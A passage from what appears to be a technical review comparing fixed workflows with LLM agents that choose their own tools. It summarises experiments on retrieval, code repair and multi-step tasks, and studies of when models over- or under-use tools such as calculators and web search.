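| Process mining alone | 0.10 | 0.16 | Not given |
| ReAct loop | 0.39 | 0.63 | 11.4 |
| FlowScout | 0.75 | 0.74 | 22.8 |

FlowScout's answer scores also varied about 62% less than ReAct's across ten runs of the same requests. But FlowScout took twice as long as ReAct, so a more structured system isn't necessarily faster. The tool measure may understate ReAct's performance, because a sensible route loses points if it differs from the reference record. Both systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and no task needed more than six tool calls.

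FlowScout's workflow specifies where a tool call should happen, and the model picks the tool and its arguments at that point. The results therefore support giving a weak model more structure, but they don't show that code should choose every tool.

### Requests that nobody foresaw

The main objection to a fixed order is that it covers only cases that a person or a past run has already met. El Yadouni and Li tested this with three records of a model requesting money through the payment app Venmo. For each record, they built a workflow from the other two and tried it on that one. Two of the three trials passed all seven checks.

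In the failed trial, the recipient was not among the user's friends in the app. The model had originally found this person in the phone's contacts, but the other two records used the friend list, so the workflow had no step for searching the contacts. The workflow stopped without sending a request, which was safe but didn't complete the task, and it passed one of its seven checks.

A fixed order can also prevent a system from correcting an early mistake. In the customs system, the search missed the correct heading for 35 products, and the later stages could only choose among the headings it had found. A model in a loop could have searched again, although it might not have detected the error.

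Critics also worry that a workflow designed for today's models will hold back better ones. Zhang and colleagues also ran their customs workflow with a smaller open model, which chose the same six-digit code as the larger proprietary model for 77.4% of products. They see this as an advantage because users don't have to depend on an expensive model. A critic could reply that the workflow gives a better model little opportunity to improve the result. The agreement rate doesn't show whether this is true, because Zhang and colleagues don't report how accurate the smaller model was.

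FlowScout is a slightly better test. On finance tasks, its workflow's answers scored between 0.72 and 0.73 with three different models, while ReAct's scored between 0.39 and 0.61. ReAct did worse with all three models, so there is no sign that the workflow held them back, although its nearly constant scores could mean that it limits what a better model can add. All three are well behind current models, for which the result could be different.

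In the interviews, Pan and colleagues found that teams adapt their prompts, tests and surrounding software to a particular model's behaviour, so a newer model can break the system. At least one team kept older models running for this reason.

### Known cases in code, the rest to the model

Defenders of a fixed order reply that code can handle the known cases and pass the rest to a model. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed does something similar by storing tool calls for familiar types of request. When a new request closely resembles a stored one, the system reuses those calls, so it responds far more quickly.

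The Azure system can also move a workflow back to the model. When a firmware update changed a command's output format, the code could no longer read the output. The system returned the workflow to hybrid form so that a model could interpret the new format, then promoted it again after a series of successful runs.

El Yadouni and Li propose sending a request to a coded workflow only if it closely matches a known type. Their reason is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Sending a familiar request to the model wastes some money, but sending an unfamiliar one to code could carry out the wrong procedure. If *q* is the chance that the match is wrong and *L* is the resulting loss, using code makes sense when

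qL < cost of the model's run − cost of the coded run.

Suppose code saves the shop 2p per message and a mistaken refund costs £5. The shop should use code only if fewer than 0.4% of the code's matches are wrong. El Yadouni and Li didn't measure how often their own matching would go wrong.

Larson and Malik both start with the model and move work into code later. They treat a fixed order as the default once the steps are known and reliable, but not as the starting point for every new task.

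A harder problem is that a familiar request can produce an unfamiliar result. The message about order 5820 looks like any other complaint about a late parcel, so the shop would reasonably send it to code. If the carrier then reports that a neighbour signed for the parcel on Monday, the code raises no error, because the report is a valid tracking result. A workflow that ends by refunding postage could pay the customer even though the parcel arrived on the day it was due. To prevent this, the programmer could list the carrier reports the code can handle and have it pass any other report to the model.

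## Does choosing tools work better than a fixed order?

A fixed workflow can refund postage even when the parcel arrived on time, while a model that chooses its own tools can stop before it finds out what happened. Which approach is better depends on what each tool costs, how good the model's judgment is and how much a correct answer matters.

Suppose a system answers questions with a database lookup and a web search. The lookup uses 1 unit of resources and answers 70% of questions. The search uses 3 units and answers the rest. A fixed workflow that always runs both uses 4 units per question and answers every question.

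A model could instead read the result of the lookup and search only when that result seems insufficient. If it always judges correctly, the system searches for 30% of questions and still succeeds every time. The average cost is

1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9

Now suppose the model wrongly accepts 10% of the insufficient lookups. It searches for only 27% of questions, so the cost falls to 1.81, but it gets 3% of all questions wrong. If a correct answer is worth V, always running both tools is better when

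V − 4 > 0.97V − 1.81

which means when V is more than 73. The threshold drops quickly as the model's judgement gets worse:

| Insufficient lookups wrongly accepted | Average cost | Success | Running both wins if a correct answer is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.89 | 99.7% | 703 |
| 5% | 1.86 | 98.5% | 143 |
| 10% | 1.81 | 97% | 73 |
| 50% | 1.45 | 85% | 17 |

The opposite mistake, searching after a lookup that was good enough, wastes money but doesn't produce a wrong answer. The figures also leave out the extra model request that judges the lookup. If that request costs more than 2.1, the fixed workflow is cheaper even when the model never makes a mistake.

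A coded branch may save as much. If the database returns an empty record whenever it lacks the answer, the rule "search if the record is empty" costs 1.9 and never fails. The model's judgement is useful only when a rule can't check whether the result answers the question, for example when a record describes the right product but omits the detail the customer asked about.

Experiments can test how often models misjudge in practice and whether a fixed order does better. Several groups have run both arrangements on the same tasks, and their results differ on which works better.

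### Three tools in all six orders

Hasegawa, Imrattanatrai and colleagues (2025) tested the order of tool calls directly in *TAMA*. Their system answers questions from people who are assembling something, such as whether they should have attached a part differently. It has a video of the work so far, a set of instructions and a picture of the finished object. A model that can read images runs in a loop with four tools, which let it sample frames from any stretch of the video, zoom in on a frame, open the instructions or open the picture.

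For the fixed version, Hasegawa and colleagues kept three of the tools and dropped the zoom tool. They also fixed the arguments, so the frames always came at equal intervals from the whole recording. They tried all six possible orders of the three tools with three models. After each result, the model generated reasoning text but couldn't call a tool.

Free choice did better than a fixed order in 17 of the 18 combinations. In the other, Gemini 2.5 Flash saw the instructions first, then the frames, then the picture, and did about as well as with free choice. With free choice, GPT-5 mini scored 63.7 out of 100, Gemini 2.5 Flash 52.4 and MiMo-VL 7B, a small open model, 49.6.

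This is less conclusive than it looks, because the fixed version not only couldn't reorder its calls but also couldn't zoom in, look again at the ten seconds that mattered, or call a tool twice. A programmer could fix the order and still let the model write the arguments, as some designs between a fixed workflow and a loop do, but Hasegawa and colleagues didn't try this.

The harness also helped the free version by prompting the model to keep thinking when it answered too early. GPT-5 mini gave its first answer after 3.1 turns on average but finished after 8.0, so some of its success may have come from being made to check its work.

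Each score comes from a single run, and a language model graded the answers as wrong, partly right or right. The open model Qwen2.5-VL scores 44.0 in one table and 42.1 in another for what seems to be the same set-up, so a gap of two points is weak evidence of a real difference.

Hasegawa and colleagues also compared free choice with three simpler methods on seven models. Free choice scored highest with only three: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and MiMo-VL. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fixed two-stage method, in which the model first selects frames and then answers, scored 54.9, against 52.4 for free choice. With Claude 4 Sonnet, putting everything into one request and letting the model reason scored 56.8, against 55.6.

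Hasegawa and colleagues also tested a mixed design, in which they put evenly spaced frames into the first request and then let the model choose its tools as before. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had typically used only seven frames, improved from 52.4 to 55.0, and Qwen2.5-VL improved from 44.0 to 49.0. Scores for the other three models barely changed.

### Whether to search, what to search for and when to search again

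Retrieval makes it easier to examine these decisions separately. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed pipeline, which used a separate module for each job, with a model that had a single search tool. The model decided whether to search, how to word the query and whether to search again. The baseline was plain RAG, which always searches with the user's own words.

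| Decision | Data | Plain RAG | Fixed modules | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to search (F1) | Finance questions | 66.7 | 95.7 | 98.8 |
| | Grammar forum | 66.7 | 96.6 | 99.8 |
| | Factual claims (FEVER) | 66.7 | 87.9 | 64.6 |
| How to word the query (NDCG@10) | Average of four datasets | 50.3 | 52.8 | 55.6 |
| Which documents to keep (NDCG@10) | Average of two datasets | 45.5 | 49.5 | 43.9 |

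F1 here combines recall (the share of in-scope questions for which the system searched) and precision (the share of its searches that were for in-scope questions). NDCG@10 is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

On finance and grammar, the model was slightly better than the fixed router at deciding whether to search. The model also needed no examples, while the router compared each question with sample questions that the developers had labelled as in or out of scope.

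On FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia, the model did much worse. Its recall was 49.3, against 84.4 for the router, so the model skipped about half of the searches it should have made. Ferrazzi and colleagues attribute this to unnecessary searches, but that conflicts with their own table. Unnecessary searches lower precision but don't affect recall, which is why plain RAG has a recall of 100 even though it searches every time.

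The F1 score supports this reading. Writing P for precision and R for recall,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An F1 of 64.6 and a recall of 49.3 imply a precision of about 94. The test had equal numbers of in-scope and out-of-scope questions, so the model ran a search on only about 3% of the out-of-scope ones.

If the model in the opening example skipped half of the searches it needed, running both tools would be better once a correct answer was worth more than 17. But "in scope" doesn't mean the model needed the search. It may have already known some of the FEVER facts, in which case skipping the search saved money and did no harm.

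The model was better at wording queries than the fixed pipeline, beating it by 2.8 points on average. The pipeline used HyDE's hypothetical answers for every question, while the model could rewrite the query in any way or leave it unchanged. Most of the gain came from one dataset of general questions, where the model led by 7.8 points. On the finance and grammar data, plain RAG beat both, so the best choice there was usually not to rewrite the query.

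The fixed pipeline did best at choosing documents. It fetched 20 and used a separate trained model, called a reranker, to sort them. The free model had no reranker and could only search again. It did so for 10% of questions, and on average 53% of the documents it then received were ones it already had. This result therefore shows the value of a reranker more than that of a fixed order. Ferrazzi and colleagues suggest reranking the results of every search the free model makes.

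The free system used 3.3 times as many input tokens on average, 1.9 times as many output tokens and 1.5 times as long.

Du and colleagues tested harder questions. Besides the A-RAG system with three tools, which they designed to meet their criteria for agentic retrieval, they built a simpler version called A-RAG (Naive) with one search tool. They compared it with Naive RAG, which searches once and gives the model five passages. The scores are percentages of correct answers, as judged by GPT-5-mini:

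| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini: one search | GPT-4o-mini: free search | Gain | GPT-5-mini: one search | GPT-5-mini: free search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 38.6 | 43.8 | 5.2 | 52.8 | 66.2 | 13.4 |
| HotpotQA | 74.5 | 76.6 | 2.1 | 81.2 | 90.8 | 9.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 42.6 | 52.3 | 9.7 | 50.2 | 70.6 | 20.4 |
| GraphRAG-Bench, medical | 75.3 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 86.1 | 92.7 | 6.6 |
| GraphRAG-Bench, novels | 68.5 | 70.0 | 1.5 | 70.6 | 80.4 | 9.8 |

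Free search did better in all ten comparisons, and the gain was larger with the stronger model on every benchmark. Many of these questions need facts from several documents. To find out where a film's director was born, for example, a system may need to find the director's name before it can search for the birthplace. A single search often misses the second document. Du and colleagues read the first 100 errors that GPT-4o-mini made on MuSiQue with one search. In 36 of them, the answer was in the collection but the search hadn't found it.

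The version with free choice also retrieved far more text, 56,360 tokens per question on MuSiQue against 5,387 for Naive RAG. The fixed version always got five passages, so we don't know how it would have done with fifty. The full A-RAG retrieved only 5,663 tokens and scored 74.1 with GPT-5-mini. This suggests that free choice can help without ten times the text, but the full A-RAG also had better tools.

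A single search is also a weak baseline. On 2WikiMultiHopQA with GPT-5-mini, LinearRAG, a fixed method that links documents by the people and things they mention, scored 87.2. Letting the model search freely with one simple tool scored 70.6, and the full A-RAG, which gives the model better tools to choose from, scored 89.7.

The grading adds some uncertainty. I"Of the first 100 HotpotQA answers that the judge marked wrong for GPT-4o-mini with one search, 23 were right. At that rate, the judge wrongly rejected about 6% of all the answers, while free search's gain over one search was only 2.1 points. When replies were graded by whether they contained the exact answer, free search scored 2.2 points lower than one search in the same test.

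### Nineteen tasks with the same tools

Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, wanted to know why companies prefer fixed workflows, as Pan and colleagues had found. They built a fixed workflow for each of 19 tasks and then gave the same tools to a ReAct loop. Both ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model from 2025. The scores are mostly the share of correct answers, and the costs are in dollars per 100 examples:

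| Task | Fixed workflow | ReAct loop | Cost, fixed | Cost, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ReAct ahead* | | | | |
| Working out dates | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| Questions about a table of penguins | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic from tables | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| Naming geometric shapes | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 2.40 |
| Retail customer service | 0.52 | 0.56 | 4.75 | 7.03 |
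| Judging sentences about sport | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Medical formulas | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 1.20 |
| *Fixed workflow ahead* | | | | |
| Questions about financial reports | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| US income tax | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1.01 | 3.49 |
| Tracking where objects are | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| Electronic medical records | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Calendar scheduling | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
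| Planning meetings | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Assigning people to teams | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 1.38 |
| Airline fees | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 2.40 |
| Murder mysteries | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 1.34 |
| Planning trips | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 1.19 |
| Medical scores from written rules | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 1.29 |
| Basketball contract rules | 0.61 | 0.59 | 1.49 | 2.95 |
| **Average** | **0.64** | **0.56** | **0.70** | **1.66** |

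The fixed workflows were cheaper than ReAct on all 19 tasks and more accurate on 12. Most test sets had about 100 examples, which gives a score near 0.5 a standard error of about 0.05, so chance could easily produce a gap of less than 0.10. All seven of ReAct's leads are below 0.10, while seven of the fixed workflows' twelve leads are above it. The basketball test had only 46 examples, and the two methods differed by one answer.

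Financial reports and income tax account for just over half of the total difference in accuracy. Without them, the fixed workflows would average 0.64 and ReAct would average 0.60.

Many of the tools in this experiment are what Kumar and colleagues call pseudo-tools, each of which sends part of the problem to another language model call. A pseudo-tool might pick out the suspects' alibis from a murder mystery. In 12 of the 19 tasks, the workflow has only pseudo-tools, so those results are more about how to divide up reasoning than about when to look something up. In the seven tasks with at least one ordinary tool, such as a calculator or a database, the fixed workflows averaged 0.70 and ReAct 0.56.

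Sometimes using no tools worked best. On the penguin questions, one request with a carefully written prompt scored 0.98, well above both systems. Such prompts averaged 0.56 over the 19 tasks, the same as ReAct. They failed completely on the medical records, where the model has to read and change data that isn't in the question.

The main weakness of the comparison is that the ReAct loop got the engineers' tools but not their procedure for using them. Over about six weeks, each engineer adjusted the tools, prompts and workflows for one to three sets of tasks until they did well on practice data. The final scores come from separate test data, so they don't just reflect fitting to the practice answers. But the ReAct loop used a default prompt that software built from a short description of the task. Kumar and colleagues did this deliberately to see what happens without the knowledge the engineers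 had put into the workflow.

The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of knowing a good procedure and having code enforce it. It can't show how ReAct would have done if its prompt had described the same procedure. That might have helped, since the carefully written prompts without tools averaged 0.56 when they could suggest steps to follow and 0.50 when they couldn't.

Kumar and colleagues also tried giving ReAct better tools. They had a model read records of earlier runs, find recurring steps and turn them into new pseudo-tools. On a subset of eight tasks, ReAct's average rose from 0.44 to 0.54, almost matching the hand-built workflows' 0.55. The cost per 100 examples rose from $1.15 to $11.17, largely because the basketball task's cost reached $68.40.

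Automatic tuning helped fixed workflows even more. When Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly rewrote the workflows for these eight tasks, the best version averaged 0.76. That figure may be too high, because Kumar and colleagues report the round that scored best on the evaluation data. Some of the rewritten workflows solved the problems with ordinary code and never called a language model, so they are weak evidence about how a model should use tools.

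Another variant had the model write a complete program of tool calls for each example before running any of them. It averaged 0.49 and cost $0.90. It scored higher than ReAct on income tax (0.43 against 0.15) and on tracking objects (0.67 against 0.36), but scored only 0.02 on the basketball rules.

### Agentless and the repair of software

Software repair has the longest history of this kind of comparison. By 2024 many groups were building systems in which a model chose when to search code, edit files and run tests. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether this was necessary and built a fixed workflow with three phases:

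1. **Localisation.** A model picks suspicious files, then classes and functions within them, then the places to edit. A separate search adds files that resemble the bug report.
2. **Repair.** The model writes several possible patches.
3. **Validation.** The model writes tests that should reproduce the bug. Code runs these and the project's existing tests, ranks the patches and submits the best one.

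Agentless fixed 96 (32%) of the 300 real open-source problems in SWE-bench Lite, more than any open-source agent at the time, at about $0.70 each. Xia and colleagues argued that models of the day often used tools incorrectly, explored too many possible actions and couldn't recover from misleading results. An agent might take 30 or 40 turns, which made its mistakes hard to find.

Agentless differed from the systems it was compared with in more than the order of its steps. It wrote several patches and used tests to choose between them, which could also help a system that lets the model choose its tools. Xia and colleagues also found that 4.3% of the benchmark's bug reports contained the exact fix and 10% left out information needed to solve the problem.

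OpenAI used Agentless to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and o1, but its fixed workflow didn't become the usual design. *PatchPilot* (2025) classifies most existing code-repair systems as ones where a model plans the work, rather than ones that follow a workflow set by people. Developers of new models still found the fixed design useful. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, describes a simplified version of Agentless that only finds the relevant files before writing a patch, so that training can focus on the patch itself.

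More recent evidence favours free choice in some coding work. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) compares two coding agents with a workflow that sends prompts to a model, all using Qwen3-Coder to get old research code to run again. The agents did consistently better, even when the workflow's prompts contained the full context. The agents could also interact with the code as they worked, so their advantage may not come only from choosing the order of steps.

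*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) still cites Agentless as showing that a fixed pipeline fixes bugs more effectively than a model that plans as it goes. That was a fair claim about the models available in 2024, but it is weak evidence about today's models. The survey also counts coded branches and preset retries as part of a fixed workflow, so some successes that researchers credit to fixed workflows may come from systems that respond to observations. In Kumar and colleagues' retail workflow, for example, a model chooses which of several procedures to follow.

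### Why the results disagree

The answer depends partly on how much the right path varies between requests. The fixed workflow did far better on income tax, which follows the same rules for every taxpayer. Questions that depend on several documents need different searches each time, and free search did better on them than a single search. These results fit the advice of Tang and colleagues, who recommend letting the model direct retrieval when nobody can specify the path in advance, and say that a fixed workflow may be cheaper and more reliable for simpler questions.

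Extra steps can make results worse when they don't suit the questions. Maharjan and colleagues let their router split questions into parts. On software-operations documents, the first relevant result ranked higher on average. But on MuSiQue, the share of questions with a relevant document in the top five fell from 100% to 6.3%, and the average response time rose from 22 to 75 seconds. The tests were probably small, since 6.3% is about one success in sixteen, and the model had only 8 billion parameters. Switching on the evaluator and its retries lowered the overall score on both collections.

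In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared a single GPT-4.1 controller, which chose its own tools, with systems that divide the work among several roles. On ten benchmarks, the five systems with fixed procedures scored between 1.71 and 8.76 points lower than the controller. Most of those benchmarks offered only a tool for running Python, so the results are weak evidence about choosing between tools.

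GAIA is a better test because its 165 tasks mix web research, file reading and other tool use. A system called Jarvis, which always plans, assigns, carries out and then writes up the work, solved 77 tasks. The single controller solved 62 and used more tokens. This was one run, and the models carrying out the work in Jarvis could still choose tools. The result suggests that fixing the stages can help even when the steps within them vary.

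The model's strength also matters, since a stronger model seems to make better use of the freedom to choose tools and take more steps. Du and colleagues found larger gains on all five benchmarks with GPT-5-mini than with GPT-4o-mini. When they raised the limit on steps from 5 to 20 for 300 MuSiQue questions, GPT-5-mini improved by about 8% and GPT-4o-mini by about 4%.

Ferrazzi and colleagues found no such difference. They tried four sizes of the open model Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and both systems improved at similar rates as the model got larger. Their test was less direct, since on the grammar questions they measured how often a larger model's answer beat a smaller one's within the same system. The automatic judge's choices on those questions matched human annotators' only 65.4% of the time, but the task was hard for people too, and the annotators agreed with each other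 71.9% of the time.

All the models in these comparisons are weaker than the best current ones. If the pattern Du and colleagues found continues, free choice should look better in newer tests, but a stronger model would also do each step of a fixed workflow better.

Tuning may be the most important difference between the two studies, since in each one the arrangement that received more work did better. Hasegawa and colleagues designed a system in which the model chose its tools freely, and it beat fixed orders whose arguments they had not tuned. Kumar and colleagues spent weeks on fixed workflows, which then outperformed a loop where the model chose tools using a default prompt.

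The tests in *FlowScout* support the same conclusion. Its workflow, which the system refined using feedback from trial runs, beat the ReAct loop. But AFlow, another method that searches for workflows automatically, scored slightly below ReAct on answer quality. ReAct's scores also varied more from run to run than those of FlowScout's workflow, so a single run is a less reliable measure of a free system than of a fixed one.

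The cost per request also leaves out the cost of tuning. In Kumar and colleagues' retail task, the closest to the parcel shop, the fixed workflow saved $2.28 per 100 conversations and was no more accurate than ReAct. If building and tuning it took a week of an engineer's time, at $2,000, the shop would need about 88,000 conversations to recover that cost. If the model cost ten times as much per token, the shop would need about 8,800.

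## Do models choose tools according to what the task needs?

Letting a model choose its own tools helps only if the model can tell when it needs one. Tool overuse is calling a tool that isn't needed, such as searching the shop's policies for opening hours that are already in the instructions. Tool underuse is failing to call one that is needed, such as answering a question about postage refunds without looking up the rule.

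To count these mistakes, researchers must first decide which calls are needed. In earlier tests, people or a strong model usually labeled each question, and most questions were clear-cut, such as one about today's weather. But one set of labels can't fit every model, because a small model may need a calculator for 867 × 671 when a larger one doesn't.

### Taking the tool away

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measure the need for a tool separately for each model. They ask the model each question ten times without tools, and count it as needing the tool for that question unless all ten answers are right. They then offer the tool and record whether the model calls it.

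They tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models had a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems, which ranged from 21 + 59 to long chains of operations, and a search tool for the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. Qwen3-8B's results on arithmetic were:

| | Called the calculator | Didn't call it |
|---|---|---|
| **Needed it** | 438 (11.0%) | 140 (3.5%) |
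| **Didn't need it** | 1,526 (38.2%) | 1,896 (47.4%) |

The model made the wrong choice about using the calculator on 1,666 problems, or 41.7%. It called the calculator unnecessarily on 1,526 of these and failed to call it when needed on the other 140. It was still more likely to use the calculator when it needed it, doing so on 76% of those problems and 45% of the rest.

Depending on the model, action and need disagreed on between 26.5% and 54.0% of the arithmetic problems. For TruthfulQA the range was narrower, 30.8% to 41.8%. The last column below, worked out from the same counts, gives the mismatch if the model had never called the tool:

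| Task and model | Called when needed | Called when not needed | Mismatch | Mismatch with no calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Arithmetic* | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 41.7% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 26.5% | 20.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 14% | 38.5% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25% | 31% | 54.0% | 52.1% |
| *TruthfulQA* | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 32% | 18% | 31.1% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40% | 34% | 41.8% | 31.3% |
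| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 21% | 30.8% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26% | 17% | 32.8% | 27.2% |

In seven of the eight rows, never calling the tool would have matched what the task needed more often than the model's choices did. But the mismatch rate counts unnecessary calls and missed calls equally, so this doesn't make never calling the tool a good rule. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B failed to call the calculator on 140 problems where it needed one, while the rule would have missed 578.

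No model consistently overused or underused tools. Qwen3-8B overused the calculator but underused search, and Qwen3-4B did the opposite. Llama 3.2 3B called the calculator more often when it wasn't needed than when it was.

Cheng and colleagues define need strictly, counting a model as needing the tool if it fails even once in ten tries without it. A model that is right 95% of the time has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% chance of meeting that definition. When they raised the number of tries from 5 to 15, the average share of arithmetic problems that needed a calculator rose from 26.2% to 34.7%. With a looser definition, some of the missed calls would count as reasonable and some of the useful ones as unnecessary. The models are also small by current standards, so we can infer little from these percentages about the best models.

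### A signal of need that calls don't follow

Cheng and colleagues next looked inside the models for the source of the errors. As a model reads a question, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier that someone trains on these numbers. This one estimates the chance that the model needs the tool:

P(needed) = σ(w · h + b)

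Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* and *b* are weights learned from examples, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A second probe of the same form predicts whether the model will call the tool. Cheng and colleagues tested both probes on the 30% of questions they had kept out of training.

The probes could often predict both need and action. Need was easier to predict on arithmetic, where harder problems are usually longer, than on TruthfulQA, where the wording gives little sign of difficulty.

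The weights *w* of each probe define a direction in the space of hidden states. If need determined the calls, the two probes' directions should be similar. They were partly aligned in some middle layers, but almost at right angles in the late layers at the last token of the question, which determine what the model writes next. A stronger signal of need there hardly predicts whether a call will follow. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to very small models.

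Cheng and colleagues also traced individual questions through Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. In most of the mismatches, the probe correctly identified whether a tool was needed, but the model then did the opposite. This happened even when the probe's confidence was very high. They call this a "knowing-doing gap".

The probe shows that the hidden state contains information about need, but not that the model uses it, so "knowing" may be too strong a word. On arithmetic, the probe may be detecting little more than the problem's length. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about the need signal is only correlational. Their evidence about the action signal is better, because pushing the hidden state in that signal's direction reversed 66% to 100% of the mistaken decisions.

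Software can still use the need probe to control tool calls. Cheng and colleagues forced the model to begin a tool call when the probe predicted need and blocked the call otherwise. On new questions, Qwen3-8B's mismatch fell from 41.6% to 9.4% on arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on TruthfulQA. The remaining mismatches were the probe's errors, since the calls now followed its predictions. These errors affected about a fifth of the TruthfulQA questions, so detecting need is a problem there as well as acting on it.

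Asking the model whether a tool is necessary works less well. When Cheng and colleagues did this with a yes-or-no question, Llama 3.1 8B answered no for every TruthfulQA question. Asking also changed whether the models then called a tool. For Qwen3-8B, this happened on 49% of the arithmetic problems.

*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) also reports that unnecessary and missed tool calls are detectable in Qwen3 models before they write anything. It adds that stricter prompts mostly change how often a model calls tools overall, not specifically on the questions where it was about to make a mistake.

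Being able to read from a model's hidden states whether a tool is needed doesn't guarantee a better system. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small Tamil language model that, at one stage of training, called a tool for 176 of 209 opening messages that needed none. For example, it searched Wikipedia when a user wrote "hi". Its developers found a direction in the hidden states that almost perfectly separated messages that needed a tool from those that didn't. But hand-written rules already limited the calls, and steering the model along that direction raised the number of usable replies only from 91 to 93 out of 159, so the developers left the steering out.

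### Needing a tool and benefiting from it

A model may need help that the tool can't give. A search may return nothing useful, or the model may misread a good result. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, therefore measure need and benefit separately. They run each question without the tool, with a compulsory call, and with the model free to decide. The benefit of the tool, which they call its utility, is

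Δ(x) = score with a compulsory call − score without the tool

for question *x*. It is negative when the tool makes the answer worse.

In one test, seven models described 500 people, places and other entities that had come up in real conversations with ChatGPT. The tool was web search, and another model scored the factual accuracy of each description from 0 to 1. The last column below takes the better of the two forced options for each question:

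| Model | No search | Always search | Model decides (share searched) | Best choice in hindsight (share searched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
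| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

Three of the seven models scored the same when they decided for themselves whether to search as when a fixed rule made them search every time, and the other four scored lower. The rule requires more searches, though. GPT-5.5 came within 0.01 of the rule's score with a third of the searches, although it would also have scored 0.85 with none.

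The scores in the hindsight column are partly luck. GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run, so taking the better of two answers would often raise the score even if the search had contributed nothing. The room for improvement is therefore probably smaller than the gap between 0.85 and 0.94.

GPT-OSS-120B needed help describing 350 of the 500 entities, and searching improved 154 of those descriptions. It had already described the other 150 well without searching, and searching made 48 of those descriptions worse.

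Using a calculator can also lower a model's score, even though the calculator never gives a wrong result for a valid sum. On GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with very large numbers, Llama 3.2 3B called the calculator for 97% of problems and scored 0.02. When Wu and colleagues let it call the calculator for only 20% of problems, it scored 0.14. The model seems to have had trouble setting up the calculation or using the result.

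Wu and colleagues also asked each model, without mentioning tools, whether it needed help. GPT-OSS-120B's tool calls mostly agreed with its answers, while Llama 3.2 3B's were largely unrelated to its answers. GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after reporting that it needed no help, and it overestimated its need in some cases and underestimated it in others. Stronger models have appeared since GPT-5.5, the newest in these studies, but its results show that the problem isn't limited to small or old models.

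As a remedy, Wu and colleagues trained a small neural network, much like Cheng and colleagues' probe, to predict from a model's hidden state whether a question needed a tool call, and let it decide which questions received one. On the entity task, with searches allowed for at most 40% of questions, the six open models averaged about 0.74 under the network's decisions and 0.71 under their own. The comparison favours the network somewhat, because it could rank all the questions before choosing which to search, while the models' own calls counted in the order they came until they reached the limit.

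The network can also lower scores, because it predicts whether the model needs a tool, not whether the tool will help. On GSM-Hard, Mistral called the calculator for 5% of the problems and scored 0.51. With the network, it called the calculator for 43% of them and scored 0.43. Wu and colleagues also tried to predict benefit, but the gains were small and inconsistent. Benefit is harder to predict because it depends on what the tool will return and how well the model will use it.

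### Easy problems and irrelevant tools

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, concentrate on unnecessary calls. They gave models a tool for running Python code and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. For each model, they counted a problem as simple if the model solved it in at least half of eight tries without the tool, and as complex otherwise. Three of the commercial models scored as follows, in percentages of correct answers:

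| Model | Simple: no tool | Simple: tool available | Calls per problem | Complex: no tool | Complex: tool available | Calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3 | 95.0 | 0.10 | 11.2 | 17.0 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0 | 86.5 | 0.86 | 11.9 | 62.9 | 0.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.0 | 72.8 | 0.44 | 23.4 | 68.5 | 0.33 |

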